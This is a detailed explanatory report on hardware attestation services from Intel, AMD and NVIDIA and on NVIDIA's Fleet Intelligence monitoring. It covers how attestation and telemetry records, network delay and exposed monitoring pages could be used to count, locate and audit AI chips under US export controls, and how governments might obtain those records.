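AMD also offers cloud providers the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK), which does not identify the chip. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) describes it as unique to one cloud provider and one combination of firmware versions. The VLEK's certificate contains the provider's identifier in place of the hardware ID. The customer's virtual machine can choose which of the two keys signs its report, according to the Linux kernel patch *crypto: ccp: Add the SNP_VLEK_LOAD command*.

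A provider's machines share a VLEK, which makes them look alike, much as the members of an EPID group do. A thief who extracted the key from one machine could sign as any of the provider's machines with the same firmware. But each chip in an EPID group has its own key, so Intel could revoke one chip without affecting the rest.

A customer who receives a VLEK certificate can't identify the chip from it, although the attestation report could contain an identifier. It is less clear whether the VLEK hides the chip from AMD. AMD knows which provider is requesting the key, because it takes the provider's identifier from the certificate the provider connects with. A note in the VLEK definition mentions a "supplied hwID", which may mean that the provider has to submit the chip's hardware ID to get the key. But the same note appears in the VCEK specification, so AMD may have copied it from there.

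### The four services compared

IAS and NRAS check reports, so they receive a report at every attestation. DCAP's certificate service and AMD's key service supply certificates, which operators can store and reuse instead of contacting the service each time.

| Service | Learns each chip? | Learns each attestation? | Learns the requester? | Works from a cache? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel IAS (closed in 2025) | At provisioning, but not from the quotes; the linkable mode gave each chip a recurring pseudonym | Yes | Yes, the company | No |
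| Intel DCAP | Yes, when the operator requests certificates | No | Yes, the operator's account | Yes |
| AMD Key Distribution Service | Yes with the VCEK; unclear with the VLEK | Only if the verifier fetches the certificate every time | IP address with the VCEK; cloud provider with the VLEK | Yes, for up to seven years per certificate |
| NVIDIA NRAS | Yes, with every request | Yes | IP address, and the account if the customer sends an API key | No, although NVIDIA offers separate local options |

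## What does fleet monitoring add to attestation?

NVIDIA's attestation service identifies the chip it is checking and the firmware the chip runs, but does not measure how hard the chip is working. NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for data centres, also collects telemetry, meaning continuous readings such as power and utilisation. It attests the same machines under the same customer account. NVIDIA launched Fleet Intelligence as an optional tool, but announced in November 2026 that specialist AI cloud providers outside the United States would have to use it.

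### From the server to NVIDIA's cloud

The operator installs an agent, a small program that runs in the background on each server. NVIDIA (2026) publishes the agent's source code under an open-source licence, so anyone can inspect or modify it. The data takes this route:

1. The operator logs in to NVIDIA GPU Cloud, the platform that also provides accounts for NRAS, and creates an enrolment token. According to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, the operator chooses how long the token stays valid and can revoke it.
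2. The operator gives the token to the agent, which exchanges it for a second credential. The agent stores this credential and uses it for later uploads, as NVIDIA's *Usage* explains.
3. The agent reads the machine's hardware details, software versions, sensors and error records. NVIDIA describes it as read-only, meaning that it doesn't change the machine's settings.
4. The agent uploads the data to NVIDIA's cloud. The machine appears on the operator's dashboard within about five minutes.
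5. Once a day by default, the agent asks each supported GPU for signed evidence. The evidence goes to NRAS, which returns a pass or a fail to Fleet Intelligence, according to NVIDIA.

A customer can send a request to NRAS without identifying an account, but every machine in Fleet Intelligence belongs to an account from the start. NVIDIA can therefore connect the customer, the server and the result of each attestation without matching separate requests.

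NVIDIA's *Configuration* gives the intervals for each kind of data. These were the defaults in August 2026:

| Data | Contents | Default interval | Permitted interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metrics | GPU power, temperature, clock speed, utilisation and memory; the links between GPUs; the server's processor, memory, disks and network | 1 minute | 1 second to 24 hours |
| Events | Errors, warnings and changes of state | 1 minute | 1 second to 24 hours |
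| Health details | The condition of each monitored component | 1 minute | 1 second to 24 hours |
| Machine information | Hardware, and driver and operating system versions | 1 minute | 1 second to 24 hours |
| Inventory | Judging by the dashboard, the machine's GPUs, processor, network and disks | 1 hour | 5 minutes or longer |
| Attestation | Signed evidence from supported GPUs | 24 hours | 5 minutes or longer |

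With these settings, a machine uploads health data 1,440 times a day and attests once. The agent can also display the server's identifiers and network interfaces. If the machine information it uploads includes the same fields, NVIDIA receives an identifier for the server as well as those for the GPUs.

The agent keeps its own copy of the readings for 24 hours. NVIDIA's cloud keeps the data for 365 days unless the operator chooses another period. The privacy notice for NRAS sets no period, and NVIDIA doesn't say whether the operator's choice also covers the evidence NRAS has received. The company also plans to gather "anonymous signals" about faults from all its customers to predict failures, but it doesn't explain how it will make them anonymous or how long it will keep them.

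### What the operator can switch off

The operator can turn off each kind of data in the table separately. It can also exclude single components, for example so that the agent reports temperatures but not utilisation.

Longer upload intervals reduce the data further, because by default each upload covers only the previous minute of metrics and events. If an operator raised the interval to 24 hours without changing that window, NVIDIA would apparently receive one minute of readings a day.

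An operator could also turn off everything except attestation and inventory. NVIDIA would then receive daily evidence of which supported chips the operator had, but no readings of how much it used them. That would be enough to count the chips, but estimating how much computation they perform would require more data, most obviously utilisation.

In offline mode, the agent writes telemetry to files on the machine for a set time instead of uploading it. This suits sites without a network connection, and it lets an operator see what the agent collects before enrolling. NVIDIA's description of the mode doesn't mention attestation, which in this product depends on NRAS. An operator can also withdraw a machine with a single command, which deletes the agent's credentials and ends the uploads.

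NVIDIA designed these controls for a voluntary product. It has not announced which controls providers may still use once they are required to use Fleet Intelligence.

### Which chips it can attest

Fleet Intelligence attests Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. It monitors Hopper GPUs such as the H100 but does not attest them, even though NRAS can check Hopper evidence when a customer submits it directly. NVIDIA gives no reason for the difference. The agent's pre-enrolment check also accepts two older generations, Ampere and Ada Lovelace.

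For a Hopper GPU, the inventory therefore depends on what the agent reports. The operator controls the server and could modify the agent, in principle making it report chips that the operator had already sold. On Blackwell, the daily signature makes this much harder, because the operator needs the real chip to answer the nonce. The signature covers the chip's firmware and settings, but NVIDIA documents no similar signature for the power and utilisation readings, so a modified agent might falsify those on any generation.

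The gap affects chips that smugglers have already traded. C4ADS, a non-profit, examined transactions from 2022 to 2025 and traced $13.4 million of A100, H100 and AD102-series GPUs through routes in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. These are Ampere, Hopper and Ada Lovelace chips, none of which Fleet Intelligence can attest. Newer chips have reached China too. Bloomberg found Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre, and the manufacturer Gigabyte confirmed that it had shipped the servers to a customer in Malaysia, according to Lowyat.NET's *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*.

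### What "location" means

In NVIDIA's documentation, a machine's location is a label that the operator chooses. Operators sort machines into "compute zones", which can stand for data centres, states or countries. They can set a machine's zone during enrolment; otherwise the dashboard lists it as "Unassigned" until they pick one. NVIDIA documents no check on the label, so an operator could move a server abroad and leave it listed under its old zone.

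The press has described a stronger method. Tom's Hardware reported in December 2025 that NVIDIA had developed software to estimate a GPU's position from its telemetry and from network delay, the time its messages take to reach a server. *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) also says that Fleet Intelligence finds chips' approximate locations. But Tom's Hardware reported in November that NVIDIA does not automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the software.

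The documentation doesn't confirm that Fleet Intelligence uses network delay to measure position. The agent's listed components cover network cards and the links between GPUs, but none appears from its name to measure position. NVIDIA could instead measure the delay from its own servers by timing the reply to the daily nonce, but it has not documented doing so. It does receive an IP address with each upload, although the address may belong to a proxy.

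The difference matters for catching diverted chips. Suppose an operator moves a Blackwell server to a country where the chips are banned, keeps the agent running and routes its traffic through a proxy at the old site. The chips are genuine, so they pass attestation every day, and the dashboard still shows the old zone. A check on network delay might reveal the move, but the documented features would not.

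### From an optional tool to a requirement

In August 2025 NVIDIA opposed proposals to put remote "kill switches" in exported chips, arguing that hackers could use them to get into the chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). When NVIDIA announced its monitoring software that December, it called the service "opt-in" and "customer-installed", and said its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. The service, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026.

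Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that by early November NVIDIA was requiring cloud providers in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official partners. Partners get preferred access to NVIDIA's chips, so providers had a strong commercial reason to join. NVIDIA had not said whether existing partners also had to enrol.

Later that month, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, began to require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). The rules were meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls by renting chips in other countries.

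On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers" (neoclouds are cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs for AI). In the statement, quoted in Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs*, NVIDIA describes the product as a secure way for customers to confirm, when BIS audits them, which chips they have and where those chips are. NVIDIA also promised to continue checking customers' sites after delivery.

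NVIDIA said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is a small part of what the company has sold, and fewer than the "hundreds of thousands" of GPUs that NVIDIA says it runs in its own cloud service.

It is unclear who has to comply. Read literally, "non-US" describes the company, so an American provider with a data centre in Malaysia would be exempt. But CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* describes the rule as applying to some AI data centres outside the United States, which would include the one in Malaysia. On either reading, a university or manufacturer that buys GPUs for its own use would be exempt, because it is not a cloud provider.

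NVIDIA gave no start date and did not explain how it would check locations during audits, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out. It also has not disclosed penalties or enforcement procedures, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. The company could presumably refuse to sell more chips to a provider that did not enrol, but it has not announced it would.

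It is also unknown what BIS's auditors will see. NVIDIA's wording suggests that customers will produce the proof, and operators can already download an inventory report as a CSV file. Anyone can edit a CSV file, so a careful auditor would want to compare it with NVIDIA's own copy of the data. If NVIDIA supplied the records directly, the auditor would not need to trust the operator as much, but the operator would lose control over what the auditor received. The amount of detail could also vary widely, since an audit might need only a list of chips and their zones, while NVIDIA may hold a year of minute-by-minute readings from the same machines.

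### Will it catch diverted chips?

NVIDIA presents the requirement as a way to combat "possible smuggling and diversion". Three days after the announcement, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded before the Senate Banking Committee that people were smuggling computers with NVIDIA chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that NVIDIA had complied with export controls.

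A smuggler has no reason to run the agent, so Fleet Intelligence would mostly expose missing chips. NVIDIA or an auditor could compare the GPUs that a provider bought with those reporting from its machines, and ask where the others are. In the Malaysian case, the provider would have had to explain why its new Blackwell servers never appeared or had stopped reporting. Some alarms would be false, because a chip also stops reporting when it is broken, in storage or properly withdrawn from the service.

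Daily attestation requires an enrolled Blackwell chip to answer a new nonce each day, whereas an inspection is accurate only for the day of the visit. US and Singaporean authorities have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, over suspected diversion, and the company denies wrongdoing. Before the announcement, Huang had defended NVIDIA's sales to Megaspeed by saying that NVIDIA had "counted every one" of its GPUs, but a count of that kind can't show what happens to the chips afterwards.

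Fleet Intelligence does much less about remote access. In his opening statement, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott listed remote use of chips abroad as one of three ways around the controls, along with smuggling and intermediaries in third countries (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A GPU that a Chinese developer rents in Malaysia can stay in its approved location and pass every attestation. None of the data that Fleet Intelligence is documented to collect identifies the cloud provider's customers. NVIDIA has instead asked cloud providers for assurances that restricted companies will not use the chips remotely, according to a CNBC report cited in World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*.

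### Objections and reactions

NVIDIA's main answer to concerns about surveillance is that the agent is read-only and its code is public. Engineers can learn what leaves the machine by reading the code or comparing it with the agent's output. This is a safeguard against hidden collection, and NVIDIA offers nothing comparable for the NRAS enclave. But the safeguard doesn't extend to NVIDIA's cloud, where the company controls who can read the data and what they combine it with.

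The agent is software that the customer installs knowingly, so requiring it doesn't contradict NVIDIA's earlier claim that the chips contain no hardware tracking. But the December 2025 announcement also called the service optional and the data "customer managed". The service is no longer optional for providers that must enrol, and whether they still manage the data depends on which settings NVIDIA lets them change.

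Early reactions from the industry concerned access to chips more than privacy. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a regional hub in Malaysia. He told Martin that the new export rules were "another hurdle" for customers who had already passed background checks, and that they risked "vilifying an entire region". His company would still adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs. This is one company's view, but it suggests that providers may accept monitoring if they would otherwise wait longer for chips or go without them.

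The Malaysian government also wants more information. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has urged NVIDIA to disclose which companies buy its GPUs, to help prevent unauthorised re-exports. The only audits mentioned in NVIDIA's announcement are those by the US bureau, and the company has not announced any arrangement to share Fleet Intelligence records with the countries where the chips are installed.

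## What can be worked out from the records?

A single attestation reveals little about an operator, but an attestation service may receive thousands a day for years. Someone with a log of them could count an operator's chips with some confidence and estimate how much computation those chips could perform. The log is weaker evidence of what the chips are doing and where they are.

In an invented example, an operator has 10,000 GPUs in 1,250 machines, eight to a machine. It sends evidence straight to the chip maker's service under a single account. The service records every request, including the certificates, the time, the network address and the software versions.

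### Counting the chips

If the operator attests every chip once a day, each day's log contains 10,000 different Device Identity Certificates, and anyone with the log can count them. Repeated requests don't inflate the total, because a chip keeps the same certificate through restarts and firmware updates.

The date on which each certificate first appears shows how the fleet has grown. If the log had 6,000 chips at the end of January and 10,000 at the end of June, the operator added an average of 800 chips a month, or 100 eight-chip machines. The log can also show repairs. When one certificate disappears from a group of eight and a new one joins the other seven, the operator has probably replaced a faulty GPU.

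The count can be too low because the log omits chips that never attest and chips that the operator checks entirely from stored copies. It can be too high if the analyst counts every certificate that has ever appeared, since some of those chips will have failed or changed owners. Counting only the certificates from the past week or month avoids most of the overcount.

A dishonest operator could also inflate the count. In a request sent directly to NVIDIA's service, the sender supplies both the evidence and the nonce. An operator who had sold a chip could therefore resend an old signed report with its old nonce. The chip would still appear in the log as present unless the service rejected nonces it had seen before. A verifier can prevent this by choosing each nonce itself.

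It can be harder to tell who owns the chips. If the operator rents machines to 30 customers and each customer uses its own API key, the fleet appears in the log under 30 accounts. A chip whose certificate appears under one account in March and another in April probably belongs to a cloud provider that rents it out, and enough such chips would link the 30 accounts.

### Counting from samples

An operator or inspectorate might attest only a random sample of chips, to save effort or disclose less. But two such samples are enough to roughly estimate the total number of chips in the fleet. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch, then count how many marked fish turn up in the next. Chips don't need marking because each already has a unique certificate.

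Suppose the operator attests 400 random chips in one week and 400 in the next, and 16 chips appear in both samples. Those 16 make up 4% of the second sample. If that sample is representative, the 400 chips in the first sample make up about 4% of the fleet:

fleet size ≈ 400 × 400 / 16 = 10,000

The estimate is imprecise because the overlap depends on chance. With 10,000 chips, two samples of 400 would usually share between 9 and 23 chips. An overlap of 16 therefore gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6,000 to 17,000 chips for the size of the fleet. Larger samples narrow the range quickly. Two samples of 2,000 that shared 400 chips would put the fleet between about 9,300 and 10,900.

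The calculation also assumes that the operator picks each chip independently and with equal probability. If the operator picks whole machines instead, 400 chips are 50 machines and an overlap of 16 chips is two machines. The estimate is still 10,000, but the range widens to roughly 3,000 to 80,000. If the operator always draws from the same 2,000 chips, the overlap rises to about 80 and the formula gives 2,000, which is the size of that pool rather than the fleet.

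Changes in fleet size between the samples also affect the estimate. If the operator doubled its fleet to 20,000 chips after the first sample, the second would contain only about eight chips from the first, and the formula would give the new size. An analyst who mistook this for the original size would overestimate it by a factor of two.

If the service keeps its records, sampling hides the size of a fleet only for a time. With a new random sample of 400 chips every week, about 8,800 of the 10,000 chips would appear in the log at least once within a year. An analyst could then get close to the true number by counting certificates, without using the formula.

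### From chips to computing capacity

A chip's certificate reveals its model, and the manufacturer publishes how fast each model can calculate. An analyst can then estimate how much computation a fleet could perform:

computation = chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Assume that each of the 10,000 chips can perform 10^15 operations a second, which is close to an H100's peak rate for the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. At 40% utilisation for 90 days, the fleet would perform:

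10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 3 × 10^25 operations

Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to pre-train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest language model of 2024. The invented fleet would need about 110 days to perform that many.

The 40% is an assumption, because attestation records don't show utilisation. At 20%, the fleet would perform about 1.6 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. If every chip ran at its peak rate throughout, the fleet would perform about 7.8 × 10^25. An analyst who trusts the chip count can treat the last figure as an upper limit for those chips, but not for the operator, who may have other chips that never attest.

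*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that regulators could look for large clusters of chips in one region. A cluster might indicate that someone was training an AI model, and its size would allow a "ballpark estimate" of the model's scale. The paper mentions a US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, which set a reporting threshold for clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second. The invented fleet can perform 10^19, a tenth of the threshold.

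An estimate of this kind gives the largest model that the operator could train if it used all its chips for one job. The daily count would still be 10,000 if the operator instead rented the chips to a hundred customers, ran existing models for the public, simulated the weather or left the machines switched on but idle. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) write in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that attestation tools in general "do not reveal how resources are actually used".

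Monfared and colleagues propose a different way to measure use, which is to give a GPU work and time it. A remote challenger sends the GPU puzzles containing fresh random values. The GPU solves them and returns a hash of the answers, and the challenger compares the average time over many rounds with a limit. A GPU that is busy with another job, or that passes the puzzles to a slower machine, should take longer. Some of the puzzles are large matrix multiplications, because these account for more than 90% of the arithmetic in language models.

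The researchers present the results as indications that a chip is in use, not as proof. Even a clear result would show only that something was occupying the chip, not which program or model it was. Some of the puzzles also add considerably to power consumption and heat.

### What the timing of requests suggests

An analyst can infer different things from the timing of requests, depending on what triggers an attestation. If a job has to wait for a program such as Trustee to release its keys, requests arrive when jobs start. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence attests once a day by default, whether or not a chip is running a job.

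Suppose the invented operator attests its chips when it launches a job. On 3 March, requests arrive for 4,096 of its chips within ten minutes. None of those chips attests again until 13 April, when requests arrive for the same group, but with eight new certificates replacing eight old ones.

The log shows that someone attested 512 machines together twice and replaced one machine in between. The operator probably started a large job in March, lost a machine in April and restarted, but a security audit on each date would produce the same log. Calling the job training is a guess, and assuming that it ran for the whole 41 days is a further guess, because it might have ended after a week and left the chips idle.

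With daily attestation, the log would contain no sign of either launch, because all 10,000 chips would attest on every one of those days. The same pattern can therefore mean different things under the two arrangements:

| Pattern in the log | Attestation at job launch | Attestation once a day |
|---|---|---|
| Burst of requests from many chips | A large job probably started, or someone checked the fleet | Probably only shows when the machines' timers run |
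| Gap in requests from a chip | The chip is in a long job, idle or switched off | The chip or its connection has failed, or the operator has withdrawn it |
| Second request soon after the first | The job restarted, or the first check failed | The machine may have restarted, or the first check failed |
| New driver version | The operator has updated the machine since its last job | The operator updated the machine within the past day |

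Version changes support the firmest inferences, because the evidence contains the version numbers. A daily log shows when an update reached each machine and which machines still run an old release. If all 1,250 machines change version on the same night, the operator almost certainly manages them centrally. The update probably also interrupted their work, since replacing a GPU's driver normally means stopping the jobs on that GPU. If 200 machines still run an old driver months after NVIDIA has fixed a flaw in it, they may be vulnerable, although the operator could have protected them in another way.

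Requests can also reveal how an operator organises its machines. If the same 512 machines repeatedly attest together at launch, they probably form a cluster with fast connections between them. Inferring the operator's time zone from the hours at which jobs start would be a guess, because automatic schedulers start jobs at night and a cloud provider's customers may live anywhere.

Telemetry supports much stronger conclusions about activity than attestation does. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that NVIDIA's fleet software captures even short spikes in power. With these readings, an analyst could replace the assumed 40% utilisation with a measured figure. Steady, heavy load on 512 machines with constant traffic between them would suggest one large job, quite possibly training. Load that rose each morning and fell at night would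 suggest a public service. The readings wouldn't identify the model or its purpose.

### Location from a network address

The simplest way to estimate a chip's location is to look up the IP address that a request came from. Companies such as MaxMind maintain tables that match IP addresses to places. Van Oorschot (2015) points out that proxy servers and anonymisers defeat this lookup, because the table gives the location of the proxy rather than the chip.

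An operator can cause the same error without meaning to. If the invented operator's machines are in Spain but its company network connects to the Internet through a gateway in Frankfurt, a lookup will place all 10,000 chips in Frankfurt. The address is better evidence of which network the request came through than of where the chips are, and the network's owner is often listed in public records.

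A GPS receiver can be accurate to about three metres, but signals may not reach the inside of a data centre, and IAPS notes that someone can fake them with equipment costing about $200. In its paper, IAPS favours measuring how long messages take, which is less precise but harder to falsify.

### Location from delay

A message can't travel faster than light. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so the time a chip takes to answer sets a limit on how far away it can be:

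distance ≤ v × t / 2

Here *v* is the speed of the signal and *t* is the round-trip time, which is halved because the signal travels out and back. If a server sends a nonce and receives the signed reply 10 milliseconds later, and the signal travels at 200 km per millisecond, the chip is at most 200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 km away.

The result is a circle on the map, and the chip may be anywhere inside it. If several servers send challenges, the chip must be where all their circles overlap. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of IAPS says that officials using this method "can rule out that the chip is further away" than it should be. Transformer also reports a successful demonstration of the method on H100s.

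For export controls, it may be enough to rule places out. A chip that answers a server in Tokyo within 5 milliseconds is no more than 500 km from Tokyo. It can't be in China, which is more than 1,000 km away, although the response time doesn't show which Japanese city it is in. IAPS thinks chip makers should take on this narrower task as soon as possible, and distinguishes it from the harder task of finding a chip that could be anywhere.

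**Added delay.** An operator can delay a reply, but this only enlarges the circle of possible locations. Suppose a chip 200 km from a server would normally answer in 2 milliseconds. If the operator holds the reply back for another 8, the server can conclude only that the chip is within 1,000 km. The delay hides the chip's position but can't make it seem closer than it is, so a regulator could require a fast reply and investigate chips that don't give one. Methods that treat delay as an estimate of distance, rather than an upper limit, are easier to fool, because an operator could move the estimated position by delaying the replies to some servers but not others.

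A verifier that assumes messages travel more slowly than they really can will underestimate how far away the chip could be. Internet traffic rarely takes a straight path and often waits in queues, so a verifier might assume a lower speed, such as 100 km per millisecond. A 10-millisecond reply would then place the chip within 500 km. But IAPS warns that a well-funded cheat could use dark fibre, private cable with no other traffic, where messages travel close to the full speed of light in fibre. The chip could then be almost 1,000 km away. Radio links are faster still, at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a verifier who wanted to be certain would have to allow for 1,500 km.

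**Signing time.** The chip also needs time to sign its reply, and each millisecond it takes adds 100 km to the limit. Ordinary attestation is far too slow. The attestations that Schambach and colleagues timed took 1.16 seconds on average, including steps other than signing. A round trip that long would allow a distance of 116,000 km, nearly three times the Earth's circumference. A verifier could subtract the usual signing time, but subtracting 1 millisecond too much would make the limit 100 km too small and might exclude the chip's true location.

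Network delay locates whichever machine sends the reply, which may not be the chip being verified. A similar problem arises on the web. APNIC's *Securing Internet geolocation* (2018) describes a scheme for verifying the locations of servers, but content delivery networks, which answer requests from many places on a website's behalf, make it harder to identify the right server to measure. With AI chips, the signature shows that the reply came from the right chip, because a nearby proxy can't sign with the chip's key.

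That protection fails if someone extracts the key, since a machine close to the server could then sign for a chip on another continent. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising a GPU by physical quirks in its hardware instead. They re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. If the method works on large fleets, it could also let a service recognise a chip whose certificate did not identify it.

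### How precise can delay be?

Published figures for the precision of delay-based methods vary widely. IAPS gives a range of about 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the method. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), which describes a working service that tolerates some dishonest measuring servers, reports locating addresses to within 100 km across much of the area it covered. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports a US bill on chip security, claims about 50 miles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), citing Tech Times, attributes a best-case figure of about 20 miles to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

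Twenty miles is about 32 km, so for one server to place a chip that precisely, the reply would have to arrive within 0.32 milliseconds. That leaves almost no time for signing or for cables that don't run straight. The server would also have to be within 32 km of the chip. Malaysia covers about 330,000 square kilometres, so a regulator would need at least 120 servers to have one that close to every point in the country. Fewer might be enough if several servers surrounded each data centre, because the circles within which they placed the chip could overlap in a small area, but only where the cables ran nearly straight.

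AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 servers could give good accuracy worldwide. With 500 servers spread evenly over the world's land, some chips would be about 340 km from the nearest one. So good accuracy could mean identifying the right country in most cases, or doing better near data centres with extra servers nearby, but it can't mean locating chips to within 20 miles everywhere.

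A limit of 20 miles would still leave many neighbouring data centres indistinguishable. If the invented operator split its fleet between two sites 15 km apart, delay would probably not show how many chips were at each, and it would not show who was using them.

By December 2025, NVIDIA had developed location software that uses a version of this method. NVIDIA had demonstrated it privately, according to TRT World. The software relies on the confidential-computing features of recent GPUs and on communication delays to servers that NVIDIA runs. NVIDIA planned to offer it first on Blackwell chips and was looking at ways to support Hopper and Ampere. IAPS estimates that a software-only system for export controls would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

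Ordinary attestation logs are a poor substitute for such a system. When a customer sends its own nonce to NVIDIA's service along with the evidence, the service has no record of when the chip received the nonce, so it can't calculate the round-trip time to the chip. It can measure the round-trip time to the machine that sent the request, but that machine may be a proxy.

A service that did measure delays could also notice when chips move. Suppose replies from the invented operator's machines normally take 3 milliseconds, and one night the time for 80 of them rises to 38 milliseconds. The operator may have moved those machines, but IAPS points out that changes in Internet routes or a data centre's connection can have the same effect. The delay is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof of a move. If all 1,250 machines had slowed down together, a new route would be the more likely explanation.

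### What exposed monitoring pages revealed

In October 2026, the Israeli security firm Lava published research showing what outsiders can learn from records about individual GPUs. The research examined DCGM Exporter, a tool that publishes each GPU's temperature, utilisation, memory, power and errors on a web page for the operator's own monitoring system. The page also includes each GPU's exact model and unique identifier (UUID).

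Lava searched for pages that operators had left open to the Internet. In four scans between March and May 2026, it found more than 2,000 servers reporting more than 12,000 different GPUs, according to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026). None of the pages required a password. Lava valued the hardware at about $100 million and linked it to nearly 300 organisations. It used the UUIDs to recognise GPUs that appeared in more than one scan, so it could count each GPU only once.

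Lava also found 12,096 servers with a second kind of open page, which came from a tool called Node Exporter and reported on NVIDIA network adapters. Some of these pages showed the server's name, operating system and firmware versions. Where a server exposed both pages, Lava could link its GPU activity to its software and network. An analyst could use an attestation log in a similar way if another source named the same machine.

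The Vanguard USA reports that nearly 60% of the GPUs showed zero utilisation when Lava checked. Lava warned that this was a snapshot and did not represent the whole industry. Still, an estimate based on capacity could be far from the actual figure. If 60% of the invented operator's chips were idle for the full 90 days and the rest ran at 40% utilisation, the fleet would perform about 1.2 × 10^25 operations instead of 3 × 10^25, but its attestation log would be the same.

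The study also shows how hard it can be to tell who is responsible for a machine. The largest group of servers was associated with Voltage Park, a GPU cloud provider, which confirmed that its customers had set up all 71 exposed DCGM Exporter pages. An analyst with only the addresses might have blamed the provider.

Location was harder to work out. In a second post on 22 October, Lava said that it had found 32 B300 GPUs, which NVIDIA can't freely export to China, at IP addresses that a lookup placed in China. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* described them as being in China Telecom's server racks. Lava, however, said that address lookups were "not definitive", because a proxy or tunnel could carry traffic through China from hardware elsewhere. It also said that it had not established any breach of export controls.

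The totals for China also differ. Help Net Security reports 1,967 GPUs, while The Vanguard USA reports 4,724, and neither explains the difference. The figures come from separate posts by Lava, so they may cover different scans.

Unlike attestation logs, Lava's data includes utilisation, but it covers only operators who left a page open, and none of the readings carried a chip's signature. Repeating the study with attestation logs would require records held by the companies that run the services. Those companies could also combine the two kinds of data. Early versions of NVIDIA's attestation results included the GPU's UUID, so NVIDIA may be able to match the UUIDs of the 32 B300s to certificates. If it can, and if it has kept its logs, it could check whether those chips have ever attested, from which addresses and under whose account.

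## Can the vendor's government obtain the records?

US law gives the government several ways to demand attestation records from NVIDIA, and it could still demand them if NVIDIA stored them abroad. There appears to be no public case of the government using these powers to get attestation records. But a company may have to keep such a demand secret, so the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

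Records could reach a government by four routes. For NVIDIA and the US government, the position is as follows:

| Route | What public evidence shows | What is legally or technically possible |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary sharing | An NVIDIA executive contacted officials who were investigating a customer, but nothing shows that the company passed on attestation records | NVIDIA could hand over records unless a law or contract forbids it |
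| Conditions on export or sale | NVIDIA has said it will require some foreign cloud providers to run Fleet Intelligence, to support US audits | The government could require vendors to report each chip's location |
| Legal compulsion | Statutes let agencies demand business records | Agencies could use a subpoena, court order, warrant or intelligence directive |
| Covert access | Hackers have broken into NVIDIA and other technology companies, but there is no known theft of attestation records | An intelligence agency could copy the records without NVIDIA's knowledge |

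### Voluntary sharing

NVIDIA's privacy notice does not mention governments, but it lists "security" among the reasons for using the data. NVIDIA could argue that this covers reporting a suspicious chip, and a customer could reply that the word refers to the security of the service.

NVIDIA talks to the Commerce Department about export controls. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), the New York Times reported that the department's investigation of Megaspeed passed to the Justice Department after a senior NVIDIA executive contacted Commerce officials. That contact doesn't show that NVIDIA supplied any records.

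Export law also gives the vendor a reason to report what it notices. Some controls apply only when an exporter has "knowledge" of a forbidden use, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that this includes awareness of a high probability of such use. Suppose NVIDIA's log showed that chips it had sold to a Malaysian company were attesting from a Chinese address. The address might be misleading, but if NVIDIA then sold the same company more chips, it would find it harder to claim it didn't know. It could protect itself by reporting the suspicion or by keeping fewer records.

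The Stored Communications Act of 1986 forbids some online services from voluntarily giving customer records to US authorities unless an exception applies, such as the customer's consent or an emergency that threatens someone's life. If the act doesn't cover NVIDIA's attestation service, it wouldn't stop NVIDIA from voluntarily giving them the service's customer records.

### The remote-access rule

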